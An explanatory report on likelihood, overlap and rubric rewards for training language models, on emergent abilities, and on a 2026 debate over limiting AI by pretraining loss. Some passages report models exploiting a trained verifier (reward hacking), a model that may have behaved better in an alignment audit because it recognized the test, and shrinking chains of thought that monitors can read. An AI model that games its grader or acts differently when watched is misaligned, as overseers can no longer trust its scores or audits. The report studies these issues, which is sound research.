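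Researchers have combined these probabilities into one reward in several ways. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFree, which multiplies them to get the probability of the whole reference. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages them. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEPO, which averages the probability of the whole reference over a group of chains and takes the logarithm of that average. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared all three with exact match and with the plain log-probability.

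The table applies the formulas to "Ice is less dense than liquid water". After the weaker chain, the seven tokens have the same probabilities as in the earlier perplexity example. After the better chain, the probability of "less" is 0.6 instead of 0.3.

| Reward | Formula for token probabilities p₁ … pₙ | Weaker chain | Better chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the model's answer equals the reference, otherwise 0 | 1 in 1.75% of samples | 1 in 3.5% of samples |
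| Probability (VeriFree) | p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ | 0.0175 | 0.035 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log pₙ | −4.05 | −3.35 |
| Average log-probability | (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n | −0.58 | −0.48 |
| Group reward (JEPO) | log of the reference's average probability over all chains in the group | −3.64 for the pair | −3.64 for the pair |

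If the reference is the only correct answer, VeriFree's reward is the average exact-match reward over all the answers the model could write after that chain. After the better chain, exact match gives 1 in 3.5% of samples and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.035 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two rewards produce the same update on average, and that VeriFree's update never has higher variance, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model samples.

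JEPO credits each chain with the difference it makes to the group reward, which is −3.64 here. Without the better chain, the group reward would be −4.05, so that chain gets −3.64 + 4.05 = 0.41. Without the weaker chain, it would be −3.35, so that chain gets −3.64 + 3.35 = −0.29. Taking the logarithm after averaging reduces the underestimate that comes from averaging logarithms.

### Why probability rewards vanish

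Suppose a proof has 200 tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.80 after one chain of thought and 0.85 after another. The probability of the whole proof is then about 4 · 10⁻²⁰ after the first chain and 8 · 10⁻¹⁵ after the second. If these probabilities are the rewards, an algorithm that subtracts one from the other gets practically zero, so the model learns nothing. Exact match gives no signal either, because the model will never write exactly this proof. The log-probabilities are −44.6 and −32.5, a difference of about 12 in favour of the second chain.

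Dividing the probability rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore their scale. But the chain with the highest product would then usually get nearly all the credit, even if several others scored almost as high per token.

The average token probability, 0.80 and 0.85 in this example, doesn't vanish either. Yu and colleagues chose it because a single improbable token, such as the first word of an unusual synonym, can dominate a product. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. However, the average also changes little when a decisive token becomes improbable. If the probability of one crucial word in the 200-token proof fell from 0.9 to 0.001, the average would drop by less than 0.005, while the log-probability would drop by 6.8.

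Unusual wording in the reference answer is less of a problem when likelihood is used as a training reward than when it is used to compare two models on a benchmark. In training, the same reference follows every reasoning chain in a group, so unusual wording tends to lower all their rewards, and comparing those rewards can still show which chain leads towards the answer.

Besides favouring better chains of reasoning, VeriFree and log-probability training directly make the reference answer more probable after the chain the model wrote. VeriFree weights this part of the update by the reference's probability, while log-probability training gives it full weight after every chain. Zhou and colleagues object that full weight may teach bad reasoning. If a chain ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference is 6, the full-weight update still trains the model to write 6 after it.

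Tang and colleagues found some support for this objection. On short mathematics answers, they got the best results by reducing the weight of this part to 0.01 or less, and they suspect that a higher weight makes the model memorize answers regardless of what the chain contains. But on long proofs, a weight of about 1 worked best.

### Results on short answers

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, then tested them on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so its score doesn't depend on the likelihood used in training. VeriFree raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a language model verifier raised it to 65.9%. On the smaller models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

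Yu and colleagues didn't limit the length of the references. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% after training with a rule-based checker, 52.0% with a trained verifier and 49.4% with VeriFree. Answer matchers graded the harder free-form benchmarks. When Yu and colleagues replaced the average token probability with the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. That drop is consistent with VeriFree's good results, which came from very short references.

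The trained verifier in this comparison came from the same project as the one Liu and colleagues' model exploited. Training with it raised the average from 40.9% to 52.0%, so a grader that models can exploit can still produce large gains. How much a model exploits such a grader probably depends on the questions, the training settings and when training stops.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the rewards most directly. They trained 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen on MATH and DeepScaleR, with 32 chains per question. The table shows the results for Qwen on MATH, with perplexities taken from one chain per question.

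| Training | Correct, greedy decoding | Correct, random sampling | Perplexity of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 |
| Exact match | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Average token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

The last row shows ordinary *fine-tuning*, which trains the model to write the reference straight after the question. As with Llama on DeepScaleR, the fine-tuned model solves only a third as many problems as the one trained with exact match, but ranks far above it by perplexity.

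For Qwen on DeepScaleR, exact-match training raised accuracy from 14.0% to 38.3% but worsened perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9. Sampling 32 chains lowered the exact-match-trained model's perplexity to about 10.8, still five times that of the fine-tuned model.

With greedy decoding, the four rewards produced nearly the same accuracy on MATH. Across the two models and two datasets, log-probability beat exact match in three of the four cases, but mostly by less than a point, and each result averages only two training runs. Switching to random sampling made a much larger difference, as it did for Llama. Accuracy fell by more than 12 points after log-probability training but hardly changed after exact-match training, so a developer who intends to sample responses would get much lower accuracy with the log-probability reward.

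JEPO reduced this loss. In a separate comparison with four chains per question, it was 3.5 to 6 points more accurate than plain log-probability in all four cases under random sampling. With greedy decoding there was no consistent difference, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that JEPO's extra complexity isn't worthwhile.

These accuracies understate the models' ability, because the evaluation also used exact match. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.2% on MATH for the same Qwen model before any extra training, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured 21.2%. Prompts may explain some of the gap, but much of the apparent gain from training probably came from learning to write answers in the form the references use. Answer form doesn't explain the fine-tuned model's low score, because that model had also learned this form and still got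 only 18.3%.

Tang and colleagues likewise found that training with a symbolic checker improved accuracy on new questions without making the reference answers more probable. Such a checker rewards any answer it recognizes as equal to the reference, so the model can become more likely to answer correctly without becoming more likely to use the reference's exact wording.

### Long answers and the disappearing chain of thought

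Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained both models on two datasets with long reference answers. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with model-written responses. The table shows the results for Llama, with the average chain length in tokens.

| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: chain length | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
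| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

The model learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, as expected when the products of token probabilities vanish. Training on the log-probability reward only matched fine-tuning, and the chain of thought shrank from hundreds of tokens to about ten, including some formatting marks. With almost no chain left, log-probability training is nearly the same as fine-tuning, which explains why the perplexities match.

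The chains probably shrank because, for a given question, the untrained model assigned the reference a lower log-probability after longer chains, so training favoured short ones from the start. Chains also shrank on the short-answer mathematics sets, but there they grew back, presumably because the model needed them to find the answer.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the chains of thought long by penalizing short ones, and separately by holding the model closer to its original behaviour. Both methods preserved the chains but made the reference answers less probable. In another experiment, they first trained a model to write reference answers after existing chains, so that it would already be adapted to having a chain there. Its chains then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity was still only equal to that of a fine-tuned model.

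They suggest two possible reasons why reasoning didn't help. First, a long chain may contain so many tokens that it's hard to tell during training which of them improved the answer, though they note that this doesn't explain why the probability reward left the chains intact on short answers. Second, the model may do some of its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, so it needs a written chain less. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

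Tang and colleagues got a different result on proofs. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and at both sizes the models trained with JEPO eventually predicted unseen proofs better than the fine-tuned ones. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this training ran about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The benefit of reasoning may therefore appear only with much more computation. But the models were also larger, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered.

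A more basic problem is that both studies used only likelihood to measure results on long answers. Training on the log-probability or JEPO reward optimizes almost the same quantity that the tests measure, and nobody checked whether the models' own proofs became more valid. Tang and colleagues chose not to grade written proofs because even leading models grade them unreliably. That was reasonable in early 2025, but experts could have graded a small sample. This matters because, on short answers, the fine-tuned model had a good perplexity but solved few problems.

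Tang and colleagues graded written answers to a set of mathematics questions with mixed references, at least 40% of which a symbolic checker couldn't handle. When the same checker graded the answers, JEPO improved more slowly than checker-based training. When a language model also reviewed the answers the checker had rejected, JEPO scored slightly higher. A method that used the checker's reward on questions where any response earned one, and JEPO on the rest, did well under both kinds of grading.

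Liu and colleagues also tested a likelihood reward by grading what the model wrote. Their reward ranks the chains in a group by an adjusted perplexity of the reference:

adjusted perplexity = exp(−average log-probability / (1 + log of the chain's length)).

The length term is meant to correct a bias, but it can favour long chains. If the average log-probability is −1, the adjusted perplexity is 1.20 for a chain of 100 tokens and 1.13 for one of 1,000, even though the longer chain predicts the reference no better. This may have contributed to one failure in early versions, in which the model wrote ever longer and eventually garbled chains. In another failure, the chain shrank to as little as a keyword naming the subject of the question.

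Their final method stopped both failures. It gives an extra reward to chains that beat longer ones, gives nothing to badly formatted responses, and computes perplexity with a copy of the model that it updates only gradually. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on seven sets, including free-form questions, stories and translations, with Gemini 2.0 Flash grading the open-ended answers. Average accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 38.9% after fine-tuning and 34.6% for the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on WebInstruct was 36.6%, well above that from training with language model graders as rewards.

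This is better evidence than perplexity that likelihood rewards can help beyond short mathematics answers. It doesn't show that likelihood alone is enough, because the method depends on the extra rewards, and most of these answers are probably much shorter than a proof. Fine-tuning also did better than reinforcement learning on a test with trick questions, such as what a person thought of a conversation they had missed. The untrained model almost never declined to answer such questions, so reinforcement learning had few good responses to reward.

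### Word overlap and embeddings as rewards

Overlap scores are attractive as rewards because they take little compute. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) computed BLEU up to 48 times faster than the score of an 8-billion-parameter *reward model*, a language model trained on human preferences to score responses without a reference.

They first tested how often BLEU picks the response that users preferred, on about 900 pairs from the website Chatbot Arena. BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time with one reference from a strong model, and 74.2% of the time with five references. The reward model reached 76.7%, and always choosing the longer response reached 65.1%. BLEU's results here are much better than the 58% that Xu and colleagues found for ROUGE on expert judgements of long answers, probably in part because the references were better. With references from a very small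 Qwen model, agreement fell to 60.9%. BLEU also did badly on mathematics.

BLEU matched users' judgments less often when the reference and the responses differed a lot in length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro were on average 4.5 times as long as the responses, and agreement with them was only 69.5%. Because BLEU penalizes both short and padded responses, using it as a reward pushes response lengths towards those of the references. Reward models, by contrast, often give higher scores to longer responses.

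Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward to train three base models on 5,000 difficult instructions. A language model judge scored the models on four benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 before training, 40.0 after fine-tuning, 44.6 after training with BLEU and 45.9 after training with the reward model. The reward model's lead over BLEU was larger for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, but BLEU was slightly ahead for Llama.

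Two people also compared 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One judged the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two versions are about equally good, but this is somewhat generous to BLEU. The figures count ties in its favour, so the second person preferred the reward-model version outright in 47.5% of cases. Both annotators were co-authors, although they didn't know which model had written which response. In a separate check of individual claims, the BLEU version was more factual on two of three question sets and about level on the third.

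In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) got much worse results from overlap rewards. They trained Qwen models on three sets of long answers, including ELI5. One reward was PrefBERT, a small model trained on 19,000 human-style quality ratings to score a response against a reference. GPT-4 graded the trained models' responses from 1 to 5.

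| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 2.62 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 2.47 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.74 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.59 | 2.57 |

Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both models worse. The references are a likely cause. Fine-tuning on them lowered both models' scores to about 2.6, which suggests that GPT-4 rated many of the references below the models' own answers. Both models had also learned to follow instructions beforehand, while Chang and colleagues started from base models, which had more to gain from imitating a reference.

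The reward model's small lead over PrefBERT is doubtful. Human raters found that the 3B model trained with the reward model wrote long, wordy responses, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 overrated these for their length. Using a different model as the judge doesn't make the test reliable if the judge shares the reward's bias.

### Keywords and rubrics as rewards

Jiang and colleagues tried to keep the low cost of overlap while ignoring incidental words. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points of each reference and picks out keywords for each point, which together make up about 15% of the text. During training, a program finds these keywords in the response and compares their order with the reference:

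score for a key point = keywords in the longest common subsequence / keywords found in the reference or the response, whichever is more.

The content reward is the average over all key points, using the best match among three references. The style reward comes from short programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that check features such as length and formatting. The total reward, called RLVRR, is the average of the content and style rewards.

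Keyword scoring can also rank wrong answers above correct ones. Suppose the keywords for the ice example are "less dense" and "liquid water". Response A, which correctly says that water expands, contains neither and gets 0. Response B, which says "more dense", contains only "liquid water" and gets 0.5. The false statement "Ice is not less dense than liquid water" contains both and gets 1. Additional references would help response A only if one of them mentioned expansion.

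The method still did well in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, which trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 10,000 instructions with each reward. The open-ended average covers five benchmarks, including Arena-Hard and IFEval, which are also shown separately. A language model judges the Arena-Hard responses, and programs check whether the IFEval responses follow instructions about their form.

| Training | Open-ended average | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
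|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 8.9 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 36.3 | 53.2 | 42.3 |
| BLEU | 31.6 | 44.1 | 39.5 |
| Reward model | 37.3 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| Rubrics | 37.2 | 52.7 | 43.9 |
| Average token probability | 36.7 | 51.7 | 42.6 |
| Keywords and style | 39.8 | 54.9 | 47.8 |

About four fifths of the keyword method's lead over the reward model comes from IFEval and FollowBench, which both test whether responses satisfy stated constraints, a skill similar to the one the style programs train. On Arena-Hard, the lead is only 1.4 points. The result is therefore good evidence that the method teaches models to follow instructions about form, but weaker evidence that it improves the content of their answers. Jiang and colleagues also report small gains on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, which don't resemble the reward.

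Training with BLEU as the reward did worse than fine-tuning in Jiang and colleagues' study but better in Chang and colleagues', although both studies started from the same base model. Chang and colleagues trained on the instructions with the lowest initial BLEU scores, while Jiang and colleagues chose theirs at random. The studies also used different references. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a lead of a point or two in any of these studies deserves little weight.

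For the rubric reward, Jiang and colleagues followed Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method that trains on a language model's rubric grades. They used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and got almost the same result as with the reward model. The rubric version averaged 76.3 on the four tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, slightly below the 77.5 from fine-tuning. Errors that no criterion covers also don't lower the model's reward in training, and a benchmark graded with similar rubrics wouldn't reveal them.

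Liu and colleagues used rubrics without a grader. They had Qwen2.5-7B write short stories that explain social situations to autistic children, each followed by an assessment of the story against a rubric. The reward depended on how well the story predicted an assessment that met the rubric, so the story took the place of the chain of thought. Accuracy on the story benchmark rose from 50.8% with their standard method to 64.4%. Human annotators compared 100 examples and preferred the rubric-trained stories on all six criteria, which included clear structure, positive tone and suitable vocabulary. Training had used the same criteria, so the comparison confirms that the model learned the rubric but doesn't show whether the stories help children more.

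## How the choice of score changes the picture of progress

Researchers track how fast models improve by comparing the scores of larger and smaller models, or of newer and older ones. How fast they seem to improve can depend on which score is used. Exact match may stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise sharply, while the probability of the reference answer rises steadily throughout.

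### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose an answer has five tokens, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all five tokens to be right, so the model succeeds with probability p⁵. The table shows six models whose p rises in equal steps.

| Probability per token (p) | Exact match, 5 tokens (p⁵) | Exact match, 20 tokens (p²⁰) | Log-probability, 5 tokens |
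|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | −8.0 |
| 0.35 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | −5.2 |
| 0.50 | 3% | under 0.1% | −3.5 |
| 0.65 | 12% | under 0.1% | −2.2 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.2% | −1.1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | −0.3 |

For the five-token answer, raising p from 0.20 to 0.50 adds only 3 percentage points to exact match, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 45. With 20 tokens, almost all the improvement comes in the last step. The log-probability improves at every step, and most in the first.

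A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. The model with p = 0.35 gets the five-token answer right about once in 190 attempts, so on a test of 100 such questions it has a 59% chance of scoring zero.

The formula probably exaggerates the effect, because a real model's errors are not independent. A model may get every token right or every token wrong depending on whether it understands the question. In the extreme case where all five tokens are always right or wrong together, the success rate is p, so it rises as steadily as p does.

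Pass/fail grading can also create a jump when the answer is a single token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with model size but the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a threshold. Greedy decoding has this effect because the model's response switches from wrong to right as soon as the correct answer becomes the most probable. Different questions usually switch at different model sizes, which smooths the benchmark's total score. The total jumps only if many questions switch at about the same size.

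### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called *emergent abilities*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as abilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once models pass a certain size or amount of computation. Multi-step reasoning is one example. If such jumps are real and unpredictable, developers can't know in advance what their next model will be able to do.

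Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged this interpretation in 2023. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that many of the reported jumps came from all-or-nothing scores. When they plotted results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's conclusion. It reports that jumps remain on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also questions how they decided what counts as emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their emergence score is 8.5, the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. This is below the cut-off for emergence,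 even though the last step is 70 points.

Other studies looked for jumps in continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Besides accuracy, it recorded the probability of the correct option and the *Brier score*. For each question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the options' probabilities and the ideal values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower scores are better. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, while a model that gives the correct option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each scores 0.12.

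All three measures improved sharply once the model's *pretraining loss*, its average error in predicting ordinary text, fell below a certain level, so pass/fail grading can't be the only cause of the jump. But the result doesn't show that the models suddenly acquired the knowledge in these exams, because a model might know many of the answers and still guess until it learns to match them to the listed options.

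*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used a continuous measure much closer to exact match. For each answer, it took the largest loss on any token, because one bad token makes exact match fail. If a model gives four tokens a probability of 0.95 and the fifth 0.1, the average loss is only 0.50, but the largest is 2.30. The study trained models to add numbers, each from a different random seed, and tested them on sums of a different length from those in training. Under the continuous measure, the models still fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly between good and bad.

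Clusters like these can make an average misleading. If the share of training runs that succeed rises gradually with model size, the average score over many runs also rises gradually, even though hardly any individual model has an intermediate score. Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so they may see a jump that the average would hide.

The evidence suggests that all-or-nothing scoring explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps. Even the jumps it explains can matter in practice. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute also depends on what counts as mastering a task. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95 in the example above, the share of wrong answers falls from 67% to 23%, a difference that anyone relying on the answers will notice. A continuous score is better for forecasting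 that change, while exact match shows when it has happened.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than likelihood

It would be easy to forecast accuracy from likelihood if every model followed a formula like p⁵. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve benchmarks to investigate why it is hard even for multiple-choice questions. As developers use more computation, pretraining loss usually falls predictably, but benchmark accuracy rises less predictably.

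The reason is that accuracy also depends on the wrong options. An evaluator compares the probability of the correct option with the probabilities of the few wrong options listed, then records only whether the correct one is highest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these steps progressively weaken the relationship between the score and the model's scale. The table uses invented probabilities to show how this can happen on one question.

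| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability of the correct option | −2.3 | −1.2 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Graded as | correct | wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option three times the probability but gets the question wrong, because it gives even more to one of the wrong options. This might happen if the larger model has learned a common misconception. Even an accurate forecast of the correct option's probability would not reveal this error. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers may also be able to forecast how the probabilities of wrong options change with scale.

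Free-form answers could make the problem worse, because a written answer competes with every other answer the model could give, and nobody has a complete list of those answers.

### Comparing models that still fail every question

Likelihood remains useful when accuracy gives no information. A developer who wants to compare two sets of training data can train a small model on each, which takes far less compute than training two full-size models. But small models may solve none of the mathematics or programming problems on a benchmark. Even OLMo 2 7B, a fully trained open model with about 7 billion parameters, averaged only 10.4% on the programming tasks in OlmoBaseEval, the benchmark collection used for *Olmo 3* (2025). A much smaller model, or one early in training, could easily score zero.

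The developers of Olmo 3 therefore also use bits per byte, computed on reference answers. Suppose a reference solution is 300 bytes long. A small model trained on dataset A gives it a log-probability of −150, and one trained on dataset B gives it −135. Neither model will ever write this exact solution by chance, but the scores are

150 / (0.693 · 300) = 0.72 bits per byte for dataset A,

135 / (0.693 · 300) = 0.65 bits per byte for dataset B.

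If the difference holds across many problems, dataset B looks like the better choice for the full-size model. Once a model is large enough to solve a fair share of the problems, the developer can go back to accuracy. Olmo 3 7B averaged 30.7% on the same programming tasks. On mathematics it averaged 54.7%, compared with 41.7% for OLMo 2 7B.

This method assumes that the dataset that gives better likelihood in small models will also give better accuracy in large ones. The assumption is most plausible when the small models differ only in their data. Even then, dataset B might contain more text formatted like the reference solutions, which would lower bits per byte without helping the model solve anything. If the training methods differ, the comparison can fail completely, as it did in the experiments with training rewards. A developer can test the assumption by training larger models on a few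 of the datasets and checking whether accuracy ranks those datasets in the same order.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by perplexity

The choice between likelihood and task success became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Each developer would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

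The perplexity in this proposal measures how well a model predicts text. It differs from likelihood scoring of answers because it involves no questions, reference answers or graded responses. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of text *held out* of the training data, using models that had been through *pretraining*, the stage in which they learn to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the text came from OpenAI's own codebase and that the published results cover 13 models. The figures are log-perplexities, which are the same as pretraining loss.

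*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model. Such gains compound over a long text because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. For a 100-token passage, lowering log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.732 makes the whole passage more than 50 million times as probable.

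Pachocki argues that the measure summarizes broad ability in one number and remains informative after individual benchmarks become too easy. Developers can also compute it before reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. Pachocki associates values below about 0.8 with the appearance of major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. This resembles the earlier finding that abilities appear once pretraining loss falls below a certain level. However, knowing a threshold afterwards doesn't let developers predict which abilities will appear at the next one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

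OpenAI's figures also suggest that progress in pretraining has sped up. Cotra and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz cautions that the set of held-out text is small and that the figures may not fully correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely.

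Several weaknesses of likelihood scoring apply here too. Averages per token depend on the tokenizer, common and easily predicted strings can dominate them, and an average over a codebase doesn't show how well a model does at medicine or law. Competing correct wordings are much less of a problem, because held-out text isn't meant to be the one correct answer to a question. The measure is supposed to reward a model for spreading its probability over several reasonable continuations. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that the chart measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well the chart still tracks perceived performance.

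### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on it.

Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The table gives his figures as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on the post. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

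| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

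The experiments with training rewards showed a similar pattern on a small scale, with exact-match training raising a model's accuracy but worsening its perplexity on the reference answers. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues computed perplexity after reinforcement learning, while OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss before it. The near-equal losses for GPT-4o and o1 are therefore unsurprising if both started from similar pretrained models.

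Anthropic's recent figures fit Pachocki's idea much better. The article in 机器之心 gives the loss and capability score of seven Claude models from 2026, three of them unreleased. The losses fall from 0.250 to 0.225 while the scores rise from 169.9 to 186.3. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the remaining pair, an unreleased model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less. Loss therefore seems to rank one company's models well while its other training methods change little, but it can fail badly when those methods change, as they did when reasoning models arrived.

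### How a limit could change the measure

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers could make the loss look worse without making their products worse. Developers are usually tempted to make their models look more capable on benchmarks, but a developer close to a limit would benefit from making its model look less capable. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, and letting the test text differ in format from the training data. None of these would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning.

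Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so changes that raise it would cost a developer almost nothing. A developer who wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which auditors could more easily detect. Kaplan doesn't assume deliberate cheating. Many choices in pretraining affect the loss, and a limit on it would give developers a reason to prefer the ones that raise it.

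The third drawback he identifies is that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can lead to reward hacking under heavy optimization.

Kaplan offers some evidence, which he calls preliminary, that larger pretrained models are easier to align. Four Claude models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time received scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. The scores fell as the pretrained models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognized the audit.

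Kaplan acknowledges that models with lower loss can do more without writing out a chain of thought, which leaves less for a monitor to read. He argues that monitor models will also improve, and that restricting only pretraining would be riskier overall. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether he is right.

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add measurements made after training: a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check unreleased models. A capability score built from benchmarks captures the gains from reinforcement learning, but it brings back the problems of grading answers. If a checker rejects more correct answers from stronger models, or wrong reference answers lower the best scores, a model could cross a capability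 limit before its measured score does.
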